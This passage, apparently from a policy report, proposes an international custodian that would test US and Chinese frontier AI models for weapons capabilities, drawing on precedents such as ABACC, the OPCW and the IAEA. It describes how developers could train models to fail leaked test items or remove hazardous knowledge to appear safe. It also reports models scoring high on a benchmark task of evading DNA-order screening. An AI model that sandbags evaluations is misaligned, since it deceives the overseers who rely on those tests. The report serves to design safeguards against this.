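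Funding is also tight. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the General Assembly approved a 2026 budget for the UN Secretariat that largely reflects proposed cuts of 15% in funding and almost 19% in posts. Agencies whose budgets need every member's consent can also easily be left short of money. The OWP's *OSCE Resolves Long-Standing Fiscal Deadlock In A New 2026 Budget* describes how Russia, Armenia and Azerbaijan each vetoed past budgets of the OSCE, the security organisation to which both Russia and the United States belong. Russia's reasons included a claim that the West had taken over the organisation. The members eventually agreed on about €123 million for 2026, some €15 million less than before.

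### A joint agency of two rivals

Brazil and Argentina run a nuclear inspection agency with only the two of them as members. In the 1970s and 1980s both countries had enrichment programmes outside international inspection, and each worried about what the other was building. Their presidents began visiting each other's sensitive plants in 1987. In July 1991 the two governments signed the agreement that created the agency, called the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The agreement came into force that December, and inspections began in 1992.

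ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes how Brazil and Argentina share control. Each country names two of the four commissioners, who set the guidelines and supervise the work. The secretariat has six Brazilians and six Argentines, and its two senior officials alternate as Secretary and Deputy Secretary every year. Eleven others provide administrative support. Each government nominates inspectors from its own country, and the commission appoints them. The 100 inspectors are not full-time employees, and between missions they work in their countries' nuclear industries. Each inspects plants in the other country.

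This arrangement lets a small staff carry out many inspections. In 2024 the secretariat called on 55 of its inspectors, who made 112 inspections and 61 visits to check plant designs, which took a total of 543 inspector-days. In 2025, according to ABACC, a roster of 98 inspectors made 119 inspections across 75 facilities.

ABACC doesn't need neutral inspectors, because Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones, and each side has a strong reason to find the other's violations. A custodian could similarly have American specialists prepare the tests for Chinese models and Chinese specialists prepare the tests for American ones. But an Argentine inspector inevitably learns something about a Brazilian plant. Brazil accepts this, but neither the United States nor China would let the other's specialists learn about an unreleased model. The custodian would therefore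 need a separate group, from neither country, to operate the machines so that the specialists never handled the model they were testing.

A commission with two members from each country can also deadlock. ABACC has some protection against this because it has worked alongside the IAEA since 1994, when their agreement with Brazil and Argentina took effect. The agencies inspect jointly, and ABACC owns only 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries, so the IAEA could still monitor the plants if the commissioners fell out. An American-Chinese agency would have no comparable backup, so it would need a fifth commissioner, acceptable to both countries, at least for deciding whether a test was valid.

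Brazil and Argentina were also already reconciling in 1991, and neither had a bomb to protect. Washington would probably be the first to object to a joint agency, because it would have to admit Chinese specialists to a place that held American companies' secrets, and it stands to gain less information than Beijing does. Beijing could object that having equal numbers of specialists would not make the two sides equally skilled if the Americans had more experience testing frontier models. Russia, Britain and France might resent being excluded, but the agency would not need their consent.

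### An institute that already tests models

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has the strongest record. According to the think tank CEPA, it has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and has early-access agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the institute was the only non-American body given access to assess its safety. It published a warning about the model's hacking ability within a week. It cannot impose decisions on companies or governments, but a custodian that only reported findings would not need to.

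China would object to the institute's close ties with the American government. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the institute, told CEPA that this partnership was "very robust", and the CEPA article attributes that to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group to which both countries belong. Bradley can imagine the institute warning China about catastrophic risks, but that would be a smaller step than working for China. The institute is also close to its own government. In July 2026 a new AI Taskforce that reports directly to the Prime Minister took responsibility for it, according to *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Verdantix. The American government might object too, if it thought a tester it shares secrets with was about to take Chinese clients.

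Britain still wants to be the go-between. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Prime Minister Andy Burnham pitched Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to control AI and notice when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors.

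The independent checks planned in the Compact therefore apply to companies. The announcement does not cover the case of two governments that will not show each other their models or test items, and it names no neutral body. The nearest thing to one is Burnham's offer to open the British institute's expertise to other countries. The immediate worry was also mainly loss of control, with weapons secondary. In the parliamentary exchange transcribed in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the Prime Minister quoted a letter from the institute about AI companies using AI to build their next models.

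The proposed international standards that the institute is due to publish before the G20 meets in Miami should provide more detail. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, Britain's first task will probably be to reach agreement on technical standards, and the obstacles include American reservations and Chinese ambitions. If somebody proposed a custodian, it would fit under the guardrail on independent experts.

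Singapore's institute would meet less resistance. It was a founding member of the international network of such institutes, and its government tries to stay on good terms with both China and the United States. China could point to the American navy's use of a Singaporean base, and the United States could worry about Chinese influence in the city, but neither objection is as strong as China's objection to Britain. Singapore has never had a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, which makes it acceptable but also means that its institute would have to borrow nearly all of its weapons knowledge.

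Private bodies raise other problems, including ties to AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by AVERI, an American non-profit that promotes the auditing of AI companies, recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, observe a waiting period when moving between industry and auditing in either direction, and eventually depend less on fees from the companies they audit. MLCommons, an industry consortium based in the United States, already writes widely used benchmarks, and its members include companies that build AI. An older proposal, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023), would also have put developers and outside evaluators in the same organisation.

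China would object that an American non-profit is subject to American courts and export law, whatever its independence rules. The American government would object that most of the staff have no security clearance and so could not legally receive classified items. Both governments would object to membership fees from the companies being tested. These groups could still help with the narrower job of overseeing the examiners. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as the OPCW can withdraw a laboratory's designation. Such a body would never have to see a weapons item.

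### Letting the rivals keep the material

The world's remaining smallpox virus has no neutral custodian and is held by the United States and Russia. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, other laboratories destroyed their samples or gave them up. Since the early 1980s, the WHO has approved only two sites at a time to hold the live virus. One is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and the other was a Moscow institute until 1994, when it was replaced by Vector, a laboratory in Siberia. WHO teams inspect both sites, normally every two years, and a WHO committee of experts reviews proposals for research on the virus.

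In an AI version of the smallpox arrangement, each state would keep its test items and models at home. The custodian would send observers to watch each side test its own models, and would hold nothing that anyone could steal. Unlike most arms-control agreements, the smallpox arrangement has lasted through the collapse of the Soviet Union and several crises between Washington and Moscow.

Its inspectors, however, check that the virus is safely stored but cannot establish that a country has no other stocks or uses for it. Vector was part of a secret Soviet biological weapons programme that worked on smallpox. In 2014 American officials found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom near Washington, and no inspector had been looking for them. An observer of AI tests would likewise miss a stronger model that a state kept elsewhere, and the states would still write and grade their own tests.

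The arrangement also depends on the WHO, and the United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave. Even so, observed self-testing is a reasonable fallback for subjects where neither state would let its items leave the country.

### The host country

The most useful thing a host country can provide is legal immunity. When a government signs a headquarters agreement with an international organisation, its police may not enter the premises without the organisation's consent, its courts may not demand the archives, and it may not prosecute staff for their official acts. A custodian's archives would include the item pool and any stored model. Without immunity, a single order from a host-country court could expose both.

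Switzerland can also grant these protections to organisations that were not created by treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a private association under Swiss law, has a headquarters agreement with the Swiss government. A custodian that began as a non-profit could ask for a similar agreement, which would avoid the need for a treaty. Geneva also has recent experience with AI diplomacy, having hosted the official US-China talks in 2024 and, in July 2026, the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Digital Journal's *Don't let AI shape humanity's future* (2026) covered.

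Russia sees Swiss neutrality as less credible than it once did. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022, and Russia put Switzerland on a list of unfriendly states. The dispute over Spiez Laboratory had already drawn a Swiss institution into the Salisbury affair. Russia's distrust would matter a great deal if it were one of the submitting states, but much less if the custodian served only the United States and China.

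Austria has been neutral since 1955 and has hosted the IAEA in Vienna since the agency opened in 1957. Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, recounts that the agency's first headquarters was the city's Grand Hotel and that, according to legend, its laboratories were in a basement kitchen. A custodian could not start so informally, because its main asset would be secrets. Austria is also an EU member, so EU sanctions and the EU's AI law apply there. For decades its criminal law punished spying only when Austria was the victim, and as a result Vienna has a great many spies.

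Singapore has no military alliance by treaty, has hosted a summit between Trump and North Korea's leader, and has a law for granting immunity to international organisations. It has less experience than Geneva or Vienna of hosting large organisations. The Netherlands hosts the OPCW satisfactorily, but China would be hard to persuade to accept a NATO member as host.

The host must also protect the building. Demonstrators forced their way into the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague in December 2021, and the organisation was still paying for the resulting security work in 2025, according to its budget decision (OPCW, 2025).

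A custodian that runs models on its own premises will need advanced AI chips, most of which are subject to American export law. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited sales of these chips to most countries, including Switzerland, Austria and Singapore. The Trump administration scrapped it in May, before companies had to comply. A host country that is not a close American ally therefore needs a written promise of hardware, which should cover replacement chips for the life of the agreement.

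### Who would work there

Nearly everyone with current weapons knowledge works for a government. In the United States, several agencies hold that knowledge, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, in a Top Secret setting. The National Security Agency has expertise in cyberattack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has most of the government's skill in testing models but no power over their release. In China, several ministries and the army have an interest, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models. Before a custodian could open, each government would have to decide which agency would nominate staff and receive the results.

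Governments could lend the custodian specialists on secondment for a few years. These specialists would bring up-to-date knowledge and their own clearances, but they would return to an employer that decides their next promotion and is bound to ask what they saw. Permanent employees would have looser ties to their home governments, but people who leave weapons work still have secrecy obligations, and governments can stop them from taking their knowledge to a foreign employer. A custodian that insisted on permanent staff would probably recruit retired officials and academics.

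Security clearance is also difficult because an international body has no intelligence service to check applicants and must rely on governments. The United States would vouch for American applicants and China for Chinese ones, and each would discount the other's assurances. The best available safeguard is to assume that every staff member reports to their home government and to limit what each person can see.

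Engineers who can bring out a model's abilities mostly learn the skill at AI companies, which can make governments suspicious of them. In April 2026, according to Asia Society, the White House forced out Collin Burns, the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. Requiring engineers to wait a long time between leaving a company and joining the custodian would ease such suspicions, but their skills would be out of date by the end. A six-month wait might be a tolerable compromise, combined with a much longer ban on testing a former employer's models.

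American export rules could also shut out the custodian's staff. Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department used these rules in 2026 to bar "foreign nationals" from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A Swiss engineer at a custodian is a foreign national under American law, so the United States would have to exempt the custodian's staff from such orders in advance.

The OPCW usually limits staff to seven years of service. Its members adopted the principle of limited tenure in 1999, and the OPCW (2003) later settled the details. The limit shares posts among more countries and makes it harder for anyone to gain too much personal power, but it also means losing experienced staff. In a 2023 decision that let the Director-General extend up to ten people's terms by a year at a time, for at most three years, the OPCW (2023) conceded that the policy might limit the Secretariat's ability to do its job.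 In March 2025 the OPCW (2025) went further and allowed former staff to return once for a second seven-year term, normally after three years away. Returning staff may fill no more than 20 posts at any one time.

Staff departures would harm a custodian more than they harm the OPCW, which loses a chemist when an inspector leaves, because a departing item writer would still remember some of the test items. Short terms also suit AI engineers, whose skills date quickly, better than they suit item specialists. It would make sense to rotate the engineers every three or four years, keep the item specialists for ten or more, and promise to retire the items a specialist has read when that person leaves.

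Governments will want a veto over individual staff members. Under an IAEA safeguards agreement, a state can object to an inspector when the agency proposes one or at any time afterwards, and the agency must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the agency's Board can take up the matter. Iran used this right in September 2023 to exclude several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said they made up about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. Iran stayed within the letter of its agreement, but the IAEA lost much of its best knowledge of Iran's enrichment plants. In February 2026 the agency stopped all its field verification in Iran, as the Director General told the Board that June (IAEA, 2026).

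The OPCW has a better rule. A state can reject an inspector when it receives the list of names, but it may not remove anyone from the team once the OPCW notifies it of an inspection. A custodian could adopt this rule and also cap the number of rejections, as some courts do when lawyers challenge jurors. Nationality restrictions are less contentious. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as reproduced on the legal site acts.co.za, lets only citizens of member states serve as inspectors or Director-General. A two-state custodian that copied this restriction would need an exception to employ any neutral staff.

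### Why nuclear items are the hardest case

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I bars them from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone and from helping any state outside the five to make them. Showing a Swiss or Singaporean official a question about weapon design, with its reference answer, could count as such help. The countries that look most neutral are all outside the five, so staff from those countries could not read a custodian's nuclear questions without risking a breach of the treaty.

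A lawyer could argue that an official who reads an item in a locked room is not helping Switzerland to build a bomb. The IAEA has generally avoided having to make that argument by bringing in specialists from the nuclear-weapon states to examine weapons work, as it did in Iraq after the 1991 war and in South Africa in 1993, after that country had dismantled its bombs. When Libya gave up its weapons programme, the design documents went to the United States under IAEA seal in 2004.

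American law would prevent an American from showing a Chinese specialist such an item, although Article I would not, because China is already one of the five. The Atomic Energy Act treats weapon-design information as secret from the moment it is created. Foreigners can receive it only under a formal agreement, such as the one Britain has had since 1958, and nobody expects Congress to approve one with China.

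This is frustrating because the two governments' interests are closest here. Asia Society suggests that biological, chemical and nuclear risks may be the easiest early subjects for technical exchange, since neither government wants third parties to gain these capabilities. But the legal barrier applies to the test items, so a custodian might avoid it by using items that contain no secrets. From 2007 Britain and Norway worked together on ways to verify the dismantling of a nuclear warhead. Their equipment measured an object behind an "information barrier", which showed the inspectors only whether it passed. In a 2009 exercise, the two countries swapped roles and used a harmless radioactive source in place of a warhead, so the Norwegians could take full part without learning anything about weapons.

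For nuclear subjects, the custodian could use only proxy items, harmless questions chosen because success on them predicts success on dangerous ones. Each state would test its own models on the secret items at home, as the United States already does, perhaps with observers outside the room. The other side would learn less than it would from a full test, but waiting for a better arrangement might mean the agreement never starts.

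### Biology has no inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the IAEA or the OPCW. It took effect in 1975 without an inspection system, and negotiations to add one collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A support unit of three or four people in Geneva handles the treaty's administrative work.

If somebody appears to have used a biological weapon, the UN Secretary-General can order an investigation. The UN then assembles a team from a roster of experts and laboratories that member states have nominated. The UN has no permanent inspectors or laboratories for this work, though the Secretary-General did use the procedure in 2013 to investigate chemical weapons in Syria. ABACC also draws on a list of part-time inspectors, but it has a secretariat that trains them and sends them out.

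A custodian for biology would have no existing body to use as a model, but it could recruit more freely. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids every member to help anyone acquire such weapons, so it does not distinguish between citizens of armed and unarmed states. A Singaporean virologist may lawfully read whatever an American one may, subject to national secrecy rules. Much of the relevant skill is in universities, hospitals and companies, so the custodian could also recruit outside government. The UN's roster could supply candidates whom states have already nominated.

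Given these differences, a custodian could begin with biology and chemistry, where neutral staff are easiest to hire, and leave secret nuclear items until last. Cyberattack would fall in between, since the United States has decided to classify even the benchmark for its own tests of advanced cyber abilities.

### How large and how expensive

Comparable bodies vary widely in size. The OPCW has a 2026 budget of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, and plans 210 inspections of the chemical industry that year. The IAEA's operating regular budget is €436.1 million, according to its *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027*. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of inspections because it also covers nuclear power, development, safety and security, as *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* shows. ABACC had a permanent core of only 23 people in 2024.

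A custodian would need more than 23, since it would cover several weapons fields and guard its own secrets. The estimate below assumes six specialists in each of four fields and, as at ABACC, nearly as many support staff as professionals. The OPCW's whole budget, including buildings and travel, comes to about €166,000 for each of its roughly 500 staff. That figure is too low for AI engineers. OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a 2026 job advertisement, offered about $8,727 a month, or $105,000 a year, and leading AI companies pay several times as much. The estimate's €500,000 per engineer is a guess, as is its allowance for computing and premises.

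| Item | People | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons and cyberattack | 24 | €4 million |
| Engineers who run the tests and bring out the model's abilities | 20 | €10 million |
| Security, legal and administrative staff | 36 | €6 million |
| Computing and secure premises | – | €5–15 million |
| Total | 80 | €25–35 million |

On these assumptions, the custodian would cost about as much as the OPCW spends on verification. A roster of 50 to 100 part-time specialists would add a little. The number of models hardly affects the total, because the staff and the guarded building are needed whether two models arrive in a year or ten. A sudden need to run many long tasks on a very large model could push the computing bill well past the top of the range.

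Two governments that split the bill would each pay up to €17.5 million a year, which is very little compared with what either spends on AI, but they might still stop paying. The OPCW had to call on 32 member states to settle their arrears, and it can withstand some late payments because it has so many members. A custodian with two funders would lose half its income if one stopped paying because it objected to a result. The founders could prevent this by paying for the first five years in advance, at most €175 million in total, into an account that neither could freeze.

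## Writing and storing the test items

Most weapons specialists work for governments, so a custodian has to get good questions from people it cannot fully trust and keep those questions secret for as long as it uses them.

### Who writes the items

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compare ways of dividing this work within one country among government institutes, contractors, grant-funded groups and AI companies. They do not consider rival states, but their view that people overestimate how much of the work needs a security clearance is important for a custodian. Much of a biology test can measure how well a model troubleshoots ordinary laboratory methods, which are not secret.

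The custodian's own staff could write that kind of item without either government revealing anything. A recent American chemistry test shows that people outside government can do the work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions from Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests. Scale worked with the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The government chose the subject, experts put the questions together and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Scale has kept the questions private so that models can't be trained on them. About 30 leading models averaged roughly 50%, and the best scored about 67%.

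Test items written by the custodian's staff would be weakest on cyberattacks, where knowledge goes out of date within months, and on nuclear weapons, where neutral staff may not legally read the important questions.

Specialists from both governments could write better items together, but each side would learn from what the other's specialists said and even from which subjects they refused to discuss. Bucknall and colleagues list tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities among the kinds of safety work that could leak national-security information to a partner. After writing items jointly, each government's specialists would also know the questions their own country's models will face.

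A state could instead write its own items, encrypt them and give the file to the custodian. The custodian would run them on the rival's model inside a secure enclave, and nobody outside the state that wrote them would read them. Only this method would let states use classified knowledge in their items, but it has two serious problems.

One problem is the quality of the items. A state could submit questions with wrong reference answers, or questions so easy that any model would look dangerous, and no neutral person would notice. The custodian could catch some of these flaws without reading the items, by running the sealed set on open-weight models that both sides know well. It could reject the set if weak models did as well as strong ones or if every model failed, but a cleverly slanted set would still pass.

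A sealed question also need not be about weapons. A government might use the test to find out what a rival's unreleased model has learned from private data. The custodian could limit what the government learns by releasing only a total score and accepting only items that a computer can grade. The grading requirement would rule out most long tasks, which are the most informative.

Choosing the method by subject would make sense. Custodian staff could write most of the biology and chemistry items with outside help, and sealed items would suit cyberattack. Nuclear subjects would need proxy items.

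### The American classified test

Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June, gave several US agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The process covers cyberattack but not biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".

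Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using the process as a licensing scheme. It allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers, but does not mention foreign governments.

The White House said it had finished the framework on time, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but has not published it. The framework reportedly does not cover open models. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August asking which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official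 says* that the NSA was taking a key role in the testing programme. The agency's deputy director would not say which companies had joined.

Asia Society explains the secrecy by noting that the threshold itself could reveal something about American cyber operations. A custodian is therefore unlikely to get either the American cyber items or the score at which Washington becomes concerned. An American government willing to submit models might still insist on running its own test first and treat the custodian's finding as a second opinion.

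The American process also has a flaw that a custodian could easily repeat. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, and that nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch mistakes. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

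Those centres are American, so a custodian could not use them. It could still have different people write the items and choose the score that counts as dangerous. A specialist who has spent a year on a set of questions has an interest in those questions being treated as important, and a specialist on loan from a rival government may have a stronger interest.

### Dividing the work

If six specialists write a pool of 1,000 items in one field and two colleagues check each item, each specialist writes about 167 items and checks another 333. Each therefore reads half the pool, and a disloyal one could leak it.

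Using outside reviewers sharply reduces how much of the pool any one reviewer sees. A roster of 50 part-time specialists could do the 2,000 checks at 40 each, so no reviewer would see more than 4% of the pool. They would receive items one at a time, without the author's name or any information about the rest of the pool. They would look for errors in the answer, ambiguous wording and anything too dangerous to use. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions, used a similar rule, with at least two experts from different organisations checking each question.

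This protects the pool against one dishonest person, but much less against a government that asks every reviewer from its country what they read. If half of the 50 reviewers came from one country and the custodian assigned items at random, together they would have read about three-quarters of the pool. The only complete remedy is to divide the specialists by country, as ABACC does with its inspectors. The custodian would keep separate pools for American and Chinese models, and no specialist would read the pool used to test their own country's models. Specialists from third countries could work on both.

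Using two pools doubles the writing and prevents each government from checking beforehand that its own test is fair. Lewis's story about Chinese proposals for arms-control thresholds illustrates why this matters. Governments could partly address the problem by agreeing in advance on a blueprint, as examination boards do, that lists the topics and the number of items on each. They could debate the blueprint openly without seeing any questions, and reviewers from third countries would then check that the pool matched it.

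### Proxy items and hazardous items

A hazardous item asks about the dangerous task itself, while a proxy item is a harmless stand-in. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous subjects out of training data, describes WMDP's biology questions as testing harmless knowledge related to biological threats. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used all 1,273 of those questions and treated a higher score as a sign of greater access to hazardous information.

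Developers often use both public and private tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, combines public tests with private ones on work that corresponds directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them. But most biology tests don't separate catastrophic content from dual-use research or harmless knowledge, according to *BioTIER* (2026). A custodian would therefore have to grade the hazard of every item to decide who may read it and how securely to store it.

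Proxies also avoid the problem of models refusing to answer hazardous items. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three laboratory-related tasks, including one that asked them to get round the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. The researchers disguised the purpose of that task, but three of the eight models recognised it and refused every attempt, and a fourth refused more than 90% of the time. By contrast, the models that took DualChem answered most of its ambiguous chemistry questions, even those they had flagged as dual-use.

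A proxy may be only loosely linked to the dangerous task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict success in the laboratory, and that simple statistical patterns are enough to solve some tests of DNA models. Similarly, a model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly by comparing the choices. Researchers can check for this by hiding the choices and asking for the answer.

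*ABC-Bench* also includes a simulated test that understated a model's ability. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write instructions for a laboratory robot that assembles pieces of DNA. The model often failed in simulation, partly because it did not check its own work. In the laboratory, a human assistant sent it the robot's error messages, it corrected its instructions, and all three attempts succeeded. Three attempts are few, but a custodian that relied on simulation alone might have judged the model safer than it was.

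### What recent scores show

SecureBio, an American non-profit, writes several of the best-known biology tests. Most are proxies or close to it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, on four of these tests.

| Test | What it covers | Questions | Expert reference score | Best model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
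| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 200 | 33% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | Research problems that need rare expertise | 96 | 14% | 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text questions only) | Laboratory methods in virology | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% |

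The expert figures are low because the marking is strict. In three of the tests, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16, and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000. In the molecular biology and pathogen tests, the experts answered questions matched to their own specialities, so the comparison favours them.

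Even the weakest of the 13 models beat the expert reference on both of those tests. None of the four tests is close to its ceiling, and they can still rank models. But they were useful for showing whether a model scored above the experts, and a custodian would now report the same result for almost any strong model.

The tasks in *ABC-Bench* are closer to true saturation, where a test can no longer tell good models apart. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on designing DNA fragments, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on programming the robot. Human experts averaged 33% and 20%, respectively. The highest score on evading DNA screening was 78%, against 22% for the experts. Liu and colleagues think this task was harder because nobody has published a method for it. They also concede that the experts might have done better with their usual design tools, because the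 tests required them to write code.

According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examines Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 model, the company assumes that several of its models could significantly help people with basic training to produce known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic has moved on to testing whether models can replace expert researchers or speed them up considerably. A custodian founded in 2027 would need to test for the same abilities. Items that require expert skill are also the most likely to involve secrets, so harder tests will rely less on proxies.

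### Would a test of proxies alone need a custodian?

If every test item were harmless, two governments could share a pool of them without giving away weapons knowledge. They could write the questions together, run them in a secure enclave and publish them afterwards. The custodian would need much less physical security and would face fewer legal difficulties.

The questions would still have to stay secret until the run, or a developer could train its model to get them wrong. Using new proxies for each run would reduce this risk, because each question would need protection for only a few weeks. But someone both sides trusted would have to hold the questions for those weeks and choose the sample.

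Someone would also have to show that the proxies predict performance on hazardous items, which is hard to do without using such items. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests describing each task along a set of common dimensions, then checking whether a proxy predicts performance on similar but distinct tasks. A custodian could go further and check the proxies using open-weight models. Each government would run its own secret items on the same dozen or so models at home and send the custodian only the models' ranking, so no secret items would leave either country. If those rankings matched the one from the proxies, that would be some evidence that the proxies worked.

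I would not rely heavily on that evidence. Stronger models tend to be better at everything, so almost any difficult test, even one on history, would rank them similarly. The danger is a model whose weapons ability does not match its general ability, and a developer can create one on purpose. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a method for removing hazardous knowledge that lowered WMDP scores while leaving models' general performance largely intact. A state could also train a model on secret weapons data, and questions about routine laboratory work would not reveal this.

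A test made only of proxies would therefore need a smaller custodian, more like an examination board than a secure laboratory, but it would still need one. Such a test would suit a first agreement, when the two governments mainly want to find out whether the arrangement works.

### How fast a pool wears out

Each run makes the pool less secret. If the custodian holds 1,000 items and draws 200 at random per run, an item has a 20% chance of being drawn each time. After *n* runs, the chance that it has been drawn at least once is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 67% after five runs and 89% after ten.

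Drawing fewer items slows this down but makes the score less precise. The standard error measures how far a score on a random sample typically falls from the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* items right, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The table gives the results for a pool of 1,000 and a model that scores near 50%.

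| Items drawn per run | Chance an item has been used after 5 runs | After 10 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 40% | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 41% | 65% | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 67% | 89% | 3.5 points |

A custodian has to draw four times as many items to halve the sampling error. With 200 items, a score of 50% means the true score is probably between 43% and 57%. With 50 items, the range is 36% to 64%. Published scores have the same limits. The virology test that Reflection AI used has 107 questions, so its standard error is nearly five points, and the gap between the best model's 56.4% and Beam's 52% is weak evidence that the best model is better at virology.

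The custodian does not need the same precision every time. It could start with 50 items and stop if the result was clear. A model that scored 60% against an expert baseline of 33% would be almost four standard errors above it, so asking another 150 questions would only use up items. The custodian would draw more items if the score was close to an important threshold.

The number of new items needed depends on how much reuse the custodian will accept. Suppose it draws 200 items from a pool of 1,000 for each run, then replaces *r* of the used items with new ones. If *u* items in the pool have been used before, the next run will use about a fifth of the others for the first time, which adds (1,000 − *u*)/5 to *u*. The number of used items stays steady when this equals *r*, so *u* = 1,000 − 5*r*. Replacing 100 items after every run would keep about half the pool unused, replacing 150 would keep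 three-quarters unused, and replacing all 200 would mean that no model was tested on a previously used item.

These figures are worst cases, because a developer has not necessarily read every item its model has answered. If the enclave works, the developer sees none of the items, and used ones remain as useful as new ones. But the custodian might never learn of a leak. Suppose half of a 200-item sample were old questions that had leaked, and an honest run would have scored 50%. A model trained on the leaked answers would score about 75%, and one trained to fail those questions would score about 25%.

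Mixing old and new items also lets the custodian check for leaks by comparing scores on the two halves of the same run. Without a leak, scores on 100 old and 100 new questions should differ only by chance, with a standard error of about seven percentage points for the difference. A gap of 50 points would be obvious, but a gap of ten could be chance, so a developer that had seen only a few of the old items could go undetected.

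If each country has its own pool of items, only runs on that country's models use it up. If each government submitted two models a year, the custodian would make four runs a year in each field and need 400 new items at 100 a run. Six specialists would each write about 67, a little more than one a week, which seems manageable. Scale and the government announced their agreement in February 2025 and unveiled DualChem's 600 questions in October 2026, a rate of at least 30 a month. The custodian would need about 33 a month.

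Filling the pools initially would be much harder. The same six people would need five years to write two pools of 1,000 items, so the part-time specialists would have to write most of the items. Until they finished, the custodian could draw smaller samples or rely on proxies.

Long tasks stop being useful as tests sooner because there are few of them. *ABC-Bench* has three tasks, each with up to ten variants that change the wording or details such as the DNA sequence. Variants are easy to produce, but a developer that had seen one would know most of what it needed for the others. For long tasks, the custodian should probably assume that a leak of one variant compromises all the variants of that task.

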